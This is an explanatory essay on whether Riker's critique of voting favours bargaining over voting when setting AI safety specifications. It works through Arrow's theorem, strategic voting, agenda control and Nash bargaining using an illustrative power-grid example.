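# Riker's Doubts About the Popular Will, and Whether They Favour Bargaining over Voting for AI Rules

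## Two ways to turn conflicting preferences into one set of rules

A safety specification is a formal statement of what an AI system must or must not bring about, and engineers check the system's behaviour against it. People who share an AI system often want different things from it, but the system usually has to run under one specification for all of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats some disagreement of this kind as inevitable, since AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person. Two fields offer ways to turn these conflicting preferences into a single set of rules. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into one decision, provides voting methods. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, provides formulas for dividing the benefits of an agreement among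 parties who could each refuse it.

William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in 1982 that votes do not reveal a popular will, meaning something the people as a body already want before they vote. If he was right, we lose one of the main reasons to vote on the rules for an AI system. Is that a reason to bargain over the rules instead?

A safety specification is one of three components in a plan for making AI safe, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is accurate. The paper uses "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements of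 correct behaviour, so a specification can limit costs as well as injuries. One example of a specification, from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), is an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

None of this machinery determines whose idea of "acceptable" goes into the specification. A verifier can prove that a controller follows a rule that half the population rejects. Dalrymple acknowledged that a method for making systems obey arbitrary specifications works equally well when some of the people affected had no part in writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that collective deliberation should ideally determine how much risk a society accepts. People may still disagree after deliberating, and *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the British public research funder ARIA,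 invited work on both voting-type mechanisms and bargaining formulas for irreconcilable differences.

### A power grid and three groups of customers

One example is electricity dispatch, the continuous decision about how much power each plant and battery supplies. Dalrymple listed it as a possible early use of verified AI controllers. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) also mention it in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, noting that somebody has to decide which dispatch actions an autonomous grid may take without human approval. A grid follows one dispatch schedule at a time, so its customers cannot each have their own rule.

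Suppose an AI system could run the grid under any of three rules. Rule A puts reliability first, rule B low bills, and rule C low emissions. Three equal-sized groups of customers attach the following made-up utilities to the rules and to having no AI system.

| | Rule A: reliability | Rule B: low bills | Rule C: low emissions | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
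| Group 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

These numbers are cardinal utilities, which measure how strongly a group prefers one option to another as well as the order of its preferences. They are usually defined through gambles. Group 1 rates rule A at 10, rule B at 6 and no deployment at 0, so it would be equally content with B for certain or with a lottery that has a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of no deployment.

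If the groups vote on the rules two at a time, A beats B by two groups to one, because groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B. B beats C by the same margin, because groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C. But groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A two to one, even though A beats B and B beats C.

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a majority cycle. The example has no Condorcet winner, an option that no other option beats in a majority vote between the two. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces its subject with the same three rankings. Each group has a clear first, second and third choice, but whichever rule the operator adopts, two thirds of the customers would vote to replace it with another rule on the list.

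### What Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

A natural response is to blame pairwise majority voting and look for a better method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed how little room there is for one. Arrow considered every method that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a collective ranking, and imposed conditions on it. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, gives them as five:

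- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its output is a proper ranking, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is Arrow's independence. (Bargaining theory has a different condition under the same name.)
- No one person's preferences always determine the collective ranking.

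By Arrow's theorem, no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. With only two options, ordinary majority rule meets them all. In the grid example, pairwise majority voting fails only because it produces a cycle. It meets the other four conditions, since it accepts any rankings, respects unanimity, compares options two at a time and has no dictator.

Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments, so it can be reasonable to give one up, but List explains that giving up any of them has a drawback. A method that works only for some combinations of rankings may fail when people's rankings form a different combination. A method that violates unanimity sometimes overrules everybody. Most practical proposals give up Arrow's independence. One example is the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second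 and none for each who ranks it last. If each group in the grid counts as one voter, A, B and C tie with three points each. If group 3 then changes its mind about emissions and ranks A first, C second and B last, A has four points and B still has three. A now ranks above B, although no group has changed how it ranks A against B.

Without the independence condition, many methods become available, and they can disagree. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) constructed a case with 23 voters and three options in which the same ballots produce three different winners. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which in this case discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, puts B first. Riker thought results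 like these undermined the notion of a popular will, but List reports that this reading has become less widely accepted over the years.

Arrow's theorem concerns what a method does with the rankings it receives, but people may also have a reason to submit false ones. Strategic voting means voting against one's true preference to get a better result. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system can rule it out unless chance plays a part, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in a 1975 paper. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* presents the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for methods that always name exactly one winner, have at least three possible winners, and allow voters any preferences. Any such method either has a dictator or leaves some voter, in some situation, able to gain by misreporting their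 preferences.

Suppose each group in the grid casts one vote for a rule, and A wins any tie. If all three vote sincerely, each rule gets one vote and A wins, which is worth only 2 to group 2. If group 2 instead votes for C, its second choice, C wins two votes to one and group 2 gets 5. The theorem guarantees that such opportunities exist, but it doesn't show how often they arise or how easily voters would spot them.

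Gibbard derived the result from a broader theorem about games, which also covers procedures where people submit something other than a ranking. Only a trivial procedure, in the theorem's sense, can give every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The theorem is also relevant to bargaining because it covers formulas that work from reported utilities.

Choosing by chance can remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Suppose the operator draws one group by lot and adopts the rule it names. No group can then gain by naming anything but its favourite. With the utilities in the table, each group's expected utility from the draw is 17/3, or about 5.7. But the two groups not drawn have no influence over the result. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that this is close to the best available. When voters submit strict rankings,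 every method that is proof against misreporting amounts to a lottery over schemes, each of which either lets only one person affect the outcome or allows only two options, fixed in advance, to win.

### What a bargaining problem contains

Bargaining theory starts with people who would all gain from a deal but disagree about which one to make. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash described two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, when neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

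*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) sets out the standard formal version of bargaining for two parties. The feasible set F contains every agreement the parties could make, written as the utilities it would give them. The disagreement point d lists what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A bargaining solution is a formula that takes F and d and picks one point in F. Theorists have proposed several of these formulas, based on different axioms.

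All of this extends to three parties. In the grid example each rule becomes a list of three utilities, one for each group:

- A = (10, 2, 4)
- B = (6, 10, 3)
- C = (1, 5, 10)
- d = (0, 0, 0)

The feasible set may contain more than the three rules. If the groups can agree to toss a coin between A and B, their expected utilities are the average of the two, (8, 6, 3.5). Other lotteries give the remaining points in the triangle between A, B and C. Every point in the triangle gives each group more than 0, so all three groups would rather agree on any of them than go without the system.

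The two approaches use different information about people's preferences. Voting methods usually take rankings, which don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the contest between A and B, Group 3 is part of A's majority but hardly cares which wins, rating A at 4 and B at 3. Group 2, on the losing side, rates B at 10 and A at 2. A ballot that records only the order gives both preferences the same weight.

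Arrow worked with rankings alone because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's when they have no common unit. Group 1's 10 and group 2's 10 are the tops of two separate scales. This is a serious objection to choosing the rule with the highest total utility, but it has less force against Nash's formula, which selects the same outcome even if one group's utilities are all multiplied by ten. So a method can use the strength of each person's preferences without comparing that strength between people.

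Language model training already relies on something close to a vote, with ballots that record little information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to train a model that scores responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when the people giving feedback really disagree, this training aggregates their preferences. In the idealised case, where the developer knows what share of people prefers each response in every possible pair and the scoring model can give any response any score, the scores rank responses exactly as a Borda count would. Each comparison records which response a person prefers but not how strongly, so a slight preference counts as much as a violent objection.

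Voting can use more than rankings. Dong and colleagues list approvals and utilities alongside rankings as the usual inputs from voters, and some methods use grades, so using utilities does not by itself distinguish bargaining from voting. The disagreement point is more distinctive, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the human operators who run the grid today serve group 2 fairly well, so that going without the AI system is worth 3 to that group instead of 0. Group 2's ranking of the three rules does not change, so the majority cycle remains. But in the bargaining problem, rule A now gives group 2 less than it would get without an agreement, so group 2 would refuse the rule if it were free to do so. Adding "no deployment" to the ballot as a fourth option would not give group 2 the same protection, because groups 1 and 3 both prefer rule A to no deployment and would outvote group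 2.

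## Riker's case that votes do not reveal a popular will

Riker taught political science at the University of Rochester and did much to bring game theory into his discipline. He at first believed that elections express the will of the people. By his own account, he gave up that belief only after some twenty years of thinking about Arrow's theorem and related work. He set out his reasons in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982).

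Riker uses both terms in the title in special senses. Populism holds that "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy", in a line of his quoted in Econlib's *What Is Populism?*. Pierre Lemieux explains in a review of the book for the Cato Institute that Riker's populist also believes people are free when their wishes are law. Liberalism requires only that voters can remove officials. A populist and a liberal may therefore support the same elections. Dowding (2006) points out in *Can Populism Be Defended?* that they disagree only about how to interpret the results.

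Riker attacked populism in two ways. He supposed that we know everyone's true preferences, and asked whether they add up to a popular will. He also asked what we could learn about those preferences from votes alone.

### Fair rules that pick different winners

Riker imagined an all-knowing observer, Zeus, who can see what every voter truly wants. Even Zeus, he wrote, could not predict the result of a vote without also knowing the method of counting (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014, *Empirical social choice*). The 23-voter case of Conitzer and colleagues is artificial, but Riker had a real example, in which scientists ranked possible sets of spacecraft trajectories. Of four voting methods, two picked one set and two picked another. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, would have picked a third. Results can differ this way without anyone lying or tampering with the count.

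Riker argued that every voting method violates some reasonable standard of fairness, so we can't simply pick the fairest one and ignore the others. Simple majority voting between two options comes closest, because it is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never harms an option by giving it more support. But most disputes begin with more than two options, so somebody has to cut the list to two, and the cut favours some options over others. Riker concluded that the result of a vote is sometimes as much "an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as a product of what people want.

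Voting methods only sometimes disagree. When one option has overwhelming support, most methods pick it. Riker argued that we usually can't tell whether another method would have picked a different winner, because an ordinary election uses one method and collects only the information that method needs. Plurality ballots, for example, don't record second choices, so nobody can recount them using the Borda count.

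### Cycles that the ballots do not show

Pairwise majority voting, a seemingly natural way to find a popular will, leads to a cycle in the grid example. Riker thought cycles were almost universal and mostly hidden. He relied on early calculations that treated every possible ranking as equally likely. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that, on this assumption, the probability of a cycle rises with the number of voters and options and approaches certainty when there are many options. Real opinions are not spread so evenly. Later studies allowed for groups of like-minded voters and found that cycles could be rather rare, a finding that Riker's critic Gerry Mackie emphasized.

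Even so, an election can hide a cycle. Eleven candidates ran for president of Romania in 2009, and Traian Basescu narrowly won the runoff against Mircea Geoana, by 50.33% to 49.66%. Warren D. Smith looked at head-to-head polls of the leading candidates, including a third, Antonescu. Majorities apparently preferred Antonescu to Basescu, Basescu to Geoana, and Geoana to Antonescu. Smith put the probability of at least one cycle above 99%, assuming the polls were accurate. Nobody could have made this estimate from the official results, because the runoff compared only one pair of candidates.

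### How the order of votes decides the result

When majorities cycle, something other than majority preference has to settle the matter, and often it is the order of voting. Many legislatures use the amendment procedure, in which two options go to a vote, the winner faces the next option, and the last survivor becomes policy. Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, analyses this procedure with three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle just like the one in the grid. If all three groups of customers vote sincerely, the possible agendas give these results:

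| First vote | Second vote | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|
| B against C: B wins | B against A: A wins | A |
| A against C: C wins | C against B: B wins | B |
| A against B: A wins | A against C: C wins | C |

The option entered last always wins, so whoever writes the agenda can pick the rule if they know how the groups rank the options. This power is called agenda control. Group 1 can get a utility of 10 by writing the agenda and putting rule A last, but if group 3 writes it, group 1 ends up with rule C and a utility of 1. In both cases, the winning rule has a two-thirds majority in the final vote.

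No one could detect the trick from the voting record. The amendment procedure puts only two of the three pairs of options to a vote, and the missing comparison is the one that would complete the cycle. Suppose group 1 had ranked the rules A, C, B instead of A, B, C. Rule C would then be a Condorcet winner, because groups 1 and 3 would prefer it to B. Yet under the agenda that starts with A against B, every group would cast the same votes as before, and C would win by the same margins. An observer who has only the record cannot tell whether C won because majorities prefer it to both rivals or because it entered the voting last.

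Agenda control can even produce a rule that everyone likes less than another on the list. Suppose an engineer proposes rule D, a clumsier version of A that gives the groups utilities of 9, 1 and 3.5 instead of 10, 2 and 4. The operator puts A against C, and C wins. B then beats C. In the last vote D beats B, since groups 1 and 3 prefer it. The grid runs under rule D, although all three groups would rather have A. Nurmi gives a similar example with four options.

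If a Condorcet winner exists and everyone votes sincerely, the amendment procedure selects it whatever order the options are voted on. This limits an agenda setter's power, but a setter who may add new options can look for one that beats the Condorcet winner and so creates a cycle.

### Voting for something else

So far everyone has voted sincerely. When the agenda starts with A against B and ends with C, group 1 can see that its favourite, A, would lose to C in the second vote. If group 1 votes for B in the first round instead, groups 1 and 2 give B a majority over A and then over C. Group 1 then gets 6 instead of 1.

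A majority prefers Rule A to Rule B, but B looks like a Condorcet winner because it beat each of its rivals by two groups to one in the recorded votes.

An agenda setter can still control the outcome when groups vote strategically, but may need a different agenda. Suppose all the groups look ahead, and group 1 writes the agenda because it wants rule A. It can put A against C first and enter B last. Everyone can foresee that A would beat B in the final vote but C would lose to B, so the first vote is in effect a choice between A and B. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so both vote for A, even though C is group 3's favourite rule.

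The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that switching to another standard voting method would not rule out strategic voting. Riker considered vote trading, in which legislators support each other's projects, the most extreme form of strategic voting. According to Lemieux, Riker conceded that strategic voting is unlikely except in small groups. In a large electorate, one vote almost never changes the result, and few voters know enough about others' preferences to plan around them. The argument about strategic voting therefore applies better to a committee that drafts a safety specification than to millions of customers voting on one.

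### Policies with more than one dimension

Riker's strongest reason for thinking that the grid's cycle was more than bad luck with three rankings came from the spatial model of voting, which treats each possible policy as a point. Every voter has an ideal point and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point. When voters care only about straight-line distance, their preferences are called Euclidean.

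Majority voting works well when the options differ along only one dimension. Suppose the only issue is how much extra to spend on the grid, and the three groups want 0, 10 and 30 million pounds a year. These preferences are single-peaked: the options lie on one line, and each group likes an amount less the further it is from its favourite. By the median voter theorem, the middle amount, 10 million, is a Condorcet winner. The groups that want 0 and 10 million both prefer it to anything higher, and the groups that want 10 and 30 million both prefer it to anything lower.

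Now suppose the operator decides both the change in yearly spending on reliability and the change in yearly spending on lower emissions. In millions of pounds, group 1 wants (30, 0), group 2 wants (0, 0) and group 3 wants (0, 30). These three ideal points form a triangle. If a plan is not on the side joining two groups' ideal points, moving it to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to what both groups want, and those two groups are a majority. No plan lies on all three sides, so whatever the plan, some majority prefers a different one.

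The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 how special the exceptions are. With an odd number of voters whose ideal points all differ, a plan can survive every majority challenge only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters pair off in exactly opposite directions around it. With three groups, that means all three ideal points must lie on one straight line. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, notes that an arbitrarily small change in preferences can destroy this balance. Ingham also explains that extra dimensions let people trade, each giving way on the issue that matters less to them, which creates more ways to assemble a majority against whatever policy is in place.

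Plott's result shows that most policies can lose a majority vote, but not how far a series of votes can move policy. Richard McKelvey answered that in 1976 for Euclidean preferences, and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the answer to much more general ones. It assumes only that people have continuous utilities, so that small changes in policy cause small changes in satisfaction, and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. With several policy dimensions, virtually all policies then belong to a single majority cycle. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including policies that everyone likes less than some alternative.

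The grid budget shows how this can happen. The table gives each plan's distance from the three groups' ideal points, so each group prefers plans with lower numbers. Negative amounts are spending cuts.

| Plan (reliability, emissions) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Majority that prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 22.4 | 14.1 | 22.4 | – |
| (10, −9) | 21.9 | 13.5 | 40.3 | Groups 1 and 2 |
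| (−9, −9) | 40.0 | 12.7 | 40.0 | Groups 2 and 3 |
| (38, 38) | 38.8 | 53.7 | 38.8 | Groups 1 and 3 |

Three majority votes take the grid from a modest compromise to an expensive plan that all three groups like less. At each step the majority gains very little and the outvoted group loses a great deal, but a vote between two plans doesn't record the size of gains and losses. Moving a plan to its mirror image across the line through two groups' ideal points leaves both groups exactly as well off as before, so stopping just short of the mirror image makes both slightly better off. An agenda setter can repeat this with different pairs and push the plan as far from the groups' ideal points as they like.

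Norman Schofield reached related conclusions in 1978 about the core, the set of outcomes that no group has both the power and the wish to replace. In majority voting, any majority has that power. As Nurmi summarises Schofield's work, voting games with enough dimensions typically have no core. When a core does exist and the number of voters is odd, it is normally a single policy that beats every other. With an even number, a core policy may not beat all the others directly. But Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that a chain of majority votes can still reach the core from any starting point if it is a single policy inside the policy space and preferences are Euclidean.

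These theorems are about what Ingham calls static cycles, which are facts about people's preferences. They do not predict dynamic cycles, in which a group actually adopts A, then B, then C, then A again. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, also shows that it is much easier to steer votes towards the centre of the voters' ideal points than away from it, so plausible agendas probably end near the middle. But static cycles were enough for Riker's argument. If a majority would have preferred something else no matter which option won, the winner cannot simply be what the majority wants.

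McKelvey's agenda setter also relies on short-sighted voters. In the budget example, group 1 would be foolish to support the first change if it foresaw the last. Later work found that far-sighted voters restrain a setter who must announce the whole agenda in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied a setter who instead chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Suppose rule C is in force on the grid, the operator prefers A to B and B to C, and there is time for two proposals. The operator proposes B. If the groups reject it, the operator will propose B again, and B will beat C in the final vote. If they accept it, the operator will propose A, which beats B. The groups are therefore choosing between A and B in the first vote. A majority prefers A, so it accepts B, and the operator gets its favourite rule even though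 a majority prefers C, the rule already in force, to A.

Ali and colleagues prove that this works in general if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. That condition almost always holds in spatial models with three or more dimensions. The setter also needs enough rounds and a fixed deadline, since open-ended reconsideration appears to limit the setter's power severely in other models. Under these conditions, the setter can control the outcome even when voters foresee where the agenda leads.

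Two years before the book, Riker (1980) concluded from the earlier theorems, in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, that an equilibrium of tastes exists "only rarely, if at all". Most laws nevertheless last for years. The usual explanation is that institutions, such as committees and rules of procedure, limit which options come to a vote. Riker accepted that institutions matter but called them "congealed tastes", because people choose institutions too, and those who keep losing under one set of rules have a reason to change it.

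They can also unsettle a result by proposing a new option that beats the current one, or by raising a new issue that splits the winning coalition. Riker called this art heresthetics, and thought it explained much of political history. Losing a vote gives people a strong motive to practise it, because they have to live under a policy they opposed, whereas a customer can usually refuse a bad deal. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, doubted that economic life is so different. They also thought that scholars had exaggerated the damage the instability results did to the study of politics.

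### What Riker meant by arbitrary

Riker called the results of votes arbitrary because they cannot reflect a true structure of the groups' preferences. In a cycle, those preferences give no more support to one rule than to another, so the agenda determines which rule wins. As Dowding explains, Riker did not mean that the results are random or even hard to predict. Anyone who knows the grid's rankings and agenda can predict the winner with certainty.

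Dowding finds two claims in the book. The strong claim is that no popular will exists. Even if we knew everyone's preferences perfectly, different methods would combine them differently, and Arrow's theorem rules out a method that meets every reasonable condition. So there is no single correct summary for a vote to discover. This claim doesn't depend on anyone behaving strategically. But it concerns what people prefer, and Riker hardly addressed another version of populism, in which voters honestly judge the common good and the majority is likely to be right.

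A populist could respond by choosing one method, say the Borda count, and defining the popular will as whatever wins when everyone votes sincerely. Riker's weak claim is that we still couldn't know what the popular will was. Real votes may be strategic and somebody may have arranged the agenda, so the official winner may not be the option that would have won under sincere voting. Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes Riker as writing that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

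The two claims are stronger together because the weak one helps answer an objection to the strong one. The objection is that a popular will exists at least when there is a Condorcet winner and all the usual methods select it. To know that we are in such a case, we need people's true rankings, and the weak claim is that votes don't supply them. Riker allowed one exception for near-unanimous agreement.

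The weak claim needs more evidence than the strong one. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the *Bet On It* post, objects that Riker treats anything short of certainty as ignorance. We can be fairly confident that a pension scheme is popular without proving that nobody manipulated a vote on it. This is a good objection to the quoted sentence, because a small chance of manipulation would leave most results informative. Riker's argument works only if manipulation is common as well as hard to detect. He tried to show that it was common by using historical cases, such as Lincoln's election in 1860, which Mackie later disputed.

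### Elections as a popular veto

Riker still supported democracy, but in its liberal rather than its populist form. He thought populism fails because it is "empty", in that it requires governments to carry out a popular will that votes cannot reveal. He also thought it dangerous, since rulers who believe they speak for the people can use that belief to excuse tyranny. Liberalism survives the argument because it requires elections only to give voters a regular chance to dismiss the people in power, and the results need not express anything.

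Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2021) reproduces Riker's description of what remains as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". Such a veto can at least help to prevent tyranny and keep officials responsive. Riker admitted that voters would sometimes throw out good officials and keep bad ones. Dowding defends the veto on the grounds that officials still have a reason to behave well as long as bad conduct makes dismissal more likely. This is possible if election results are arbitrary in Riker's sense, but not if they are pure chance. Critics doubt that this is enough to justify elections.

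Riker thought the main defence against populism lay in "the constitutional limitations inherited from eighteenth-century Whiggery" (quoted from his book in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2013). These limits include regular elections, a legislature with two chambers, power divided between central and local government and, less importantly for Riker, independent courts. He also hoped that more citizens would learn some social choice theory, although he expected this to take generations.

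Riker did not conclude that bargaining should replace voting. Under his liberal view of voting, the grid's customers might elect the board that writes the safety specification and vote it out when it served them badly. The board could adopt rule A, but it could not cite its re-election as proof that the customers wanted that rule.

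## The case for bargaining in place of voting

Under Riker's liberalism, the grid's customers can get rid of a bad board, but the board still has to decide which rule to adopt. Someone who accepts Riker's criticism of voting might want to settle that question by bargaining. The argument would have four steps:

1. The result of a vote has no authority as the popular will, because votes do not reveal one.
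2. A bargain needs no popular will. It only has to leave each party better off than it would be without an agreement.
3. Many bargains may do that, but a few reasonable axioms can single out one of them.
4. So people who disagree about the rules for an AI system should bargain over them instead of voting.

This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the authors discussed below makes all of it and a search found no AI researcher who does. Riker supplied the first step but drew a different conclusion from it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had already worked out much of the second step, and Nash had provided a method for the third. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that votes have no source of authority besides expressing the popular will. For example, if we should respect a vote because it treats everyone equally, Riker's argument gives us no reason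 to stop respecting it.

### Agreement without a popular will

Buchanan published two replies to Arrow in 1954, which the Edward Elgar anthology *Social Choice Theory* lists among its critiques of "social choice as social engineering". Arrow had asked whether individual rankings can produce a social ranking that is rational in much the same way as an individual's (Public Choice Society, 2024). In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, Buchanan (1954) objected to the question. He argued that only individuals have preferences, so we have no reason to expect a group's choices to be consistent. He wrote that voting and the market both rest on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek).

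Buchanan even saw some good in majority cycles. If no option can win permanently, a group that loses today can join a different majority tomorrow, and no majority can dominate the others forever. This makes his work hard to use in a case for replacing voting. If neither voting nor the market depends on the existence of a social utility, the lack of one is no reason to prefer market-like agreements to votes.

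Buchanan and Tullock took the next step in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by treating politics as a form of exchange. Two people trade only if both expect to gain, since either could refuse. The political counterpart is unanimous consent. If everybody agrees to a change, we can presume that everybody expects to benefit, and we need no theory of what the people as a body want.

In the book's fourth chapter, *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, which Econlib reproduces, Buchanan and Tullock explain how people with conflicting interests can reach agreement. On a single decision, people need side payments. For example, group 2 on the grid might offer the other groups a rebate on their bills if they accept rule B. Over a series of decisions, people can also trade votes, so group 2 might promise to support group 1 the next time the board decides on maintenance. Riker saw vote trading as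 an extreme form of strategic voting, but for Buchanan and Tullock it makes agreement possible.

Buchanan and Tullock did not want unanimity for every decision, however. When a decision needs only a small majority, other people can easily impose a policy that harms you. These external costs fall as the required majority grows, and disappear under unanimity. But the costs of reaching a decision rise, especially near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand large concessions. A rational person would choose the majority requirement that minimizes the sum of the two costs, which for most decisions is less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock reserved unanimity for choosing the constitution, which sets the rules for later decisions. The grid's customers could therefore unanimously agree to settle later disputes by majority vote, and the result would satisfy Buchanan and Tullock's standard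 of consent.

Consent also allows too many outcomes. The groups on the grid could unanimously accept any of the three rules, since every group prefers each rule to no deployment. Once one rule is in force, a move to either of the others would hurt some group, which would block it unless compensated. The argument therefore needs a way to choose among mutually beneficial agreements.

### What Nash's axioms rule out

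Nash listed properties that a bargaining solution should have, and then found the solutions that have them all. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that Nash meant the result as a description of how rational negotiators behave, but that it can also be read as a recommendation, of the kind an arbitrator might make. The argument for bargaining over AI rules depends on the second reading, but an axiom that describes hard-headed negotiators well may be a poor guide to what is fair.

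Nash imposed four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** The solution never picks an agreement if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. This rules out rule D, the clumsy version of A that an agenda setter could get adopted by majority vote although all three groups preferred A.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties could trade places without changing the problem, they all receive the same utility. This rules out a dictator. It still allows unequal results when the parties have different options or different disagreement points.
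- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change the agreement. This rules out simply adding up utilities. The totals for the grid are 16 for A, 19 for B and 16 for C, so B has the highest. If we multiply all of group 1's utilities by ten, the totals become 106, 73 and 25, and A has the highest, although no group's preferences have changed.
- **Nash's independence.** If some agreements become impossible but the chosen one remains available, it remains the choice. This rules out solutions in which the agreements that nobody adopts affect the one that everybody does.

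Majority voting cannot satisfy Nash's independence condition when there is a cycle. Suppose the agenda makes B the winner, and engineers then discover that C, a losing rule, would never have worked. Only A and B remain, and A beats B by two groups to one, so removing a losing rule has changed the winner. The same problem arises whichever rule wins, because each of the three loses to one of the others.

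Nash proved that only one solution satisfies all four axioms. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, where each party's gain is its utility minus its utility at the disagreement point. For two parties the formula is:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Kıbrıs gives a short proof for two parties. By scale invariance, we can set both disagreement utilities to 0 and choose units in which the agreement with the largest product of utilities gives each party 1. No feasible agreement can then give the two parties more than 2 in total. If one did, the parties could mix a small chance of it with the agreement (1, 1) and get a product above 1.

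We can make the feasible set symmetric by adding other pairs of utilities that total 2 or less. The parties are interchangeable in this larger problem, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require a solution that gives each a utility of 1. That agreement was already available in the original problem, so by Nash's independence condition it must be the solution there too. The theorem also holds for more than two parties.

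The symmetry axiom assumes that the parties have equal bargaining power. Kıbrıs explains that without it, the other three axioms allow a family of solutions, which raise each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. The designer of a procedure for the grid would have to decide whether each group counts equally or whether a hospital network, for instance, should have more weight than its number of meters would give it.

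### A choice that a majority opposes

No deployment gives every group 0 in the original example, so each group's gain from a rule is just its utility.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A: reliability | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Rule B: low bills | 6 | 10 | 3 | 180 |
| Rule C: low emissions | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Nash's formula picks B, even though groups 1 and 3 prefer A, because it multiplies the groups' gains together and so responds to proportional changes. Moving from A to B cuts group 1's gain by 40% and group 3's by 25%, but it multiplies group 2's gain by five, which makes the product 2.25 times as large.

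One reason for groups 1 and 3 to give way comes from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who compared the risks that bargainers would run to get what they want. If the only alternative were to accept A, group 2 would hold out for B even at an 80% risk that the talks would collapse, since a 20% chance of 10 is worth as much to it as a certain 2. Group 1 would hold out for A instead of accepting B only if the risk were below 40%, and group 3 only if it were below 25%. Group 2 has the least to lose by refusing, so the others have reason to concede. This plausibly explains why negotiators might settle on B, but it is a weaker argument that B is fair, because this reasoning rewards group 2 for getting so little out of A.

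Nash's theorem also assumes that the parties can agree to lotteries. If the grid's customers can, the exact solution is a lottery with roughly a 70% chance of B, a 21% chance of C and a 9% chance of A, rather than B itself. This lottery gives the largest product, about 199, and the groups' expected utilities are about 5.3, 8.2 and 4.5. Customers may not want to choose a power grid's operating rule by lottery, and if they exclude lotteries, Nash's original proof no longer applies.

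### Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement

Economists have long disputed Nash's independence axiom. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the other three axioms and replaced this one with individual monotonicity. Suppose new agreements become possible, but the most that each of the other parties could get stays the same. Individual monotonicity requires that the remaining party not end up worse off.

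An example adapted from theirs shows how Nash's solution can violate this. Two groups get nothing if they disagree. They can adopt a rule that gives one group a utility of 10 and the other 0, a rule that does the reverse, a compromise that gives each group 7.5, or a lottery over these rules. Nash's solution is the compromise, with a product of 56.25. Engineers then find a new rule that gives group 1 a utility of 10 and group 2 a utility of 7. Group 1's best possible utility is still 10, and for any utility between 0 and 10 that group 1 might receive, group 2 can now have more than before. Yet Nash's solution switches to the new rule, with a product of 70, and group 2's utility falls from 7.5 to 7.

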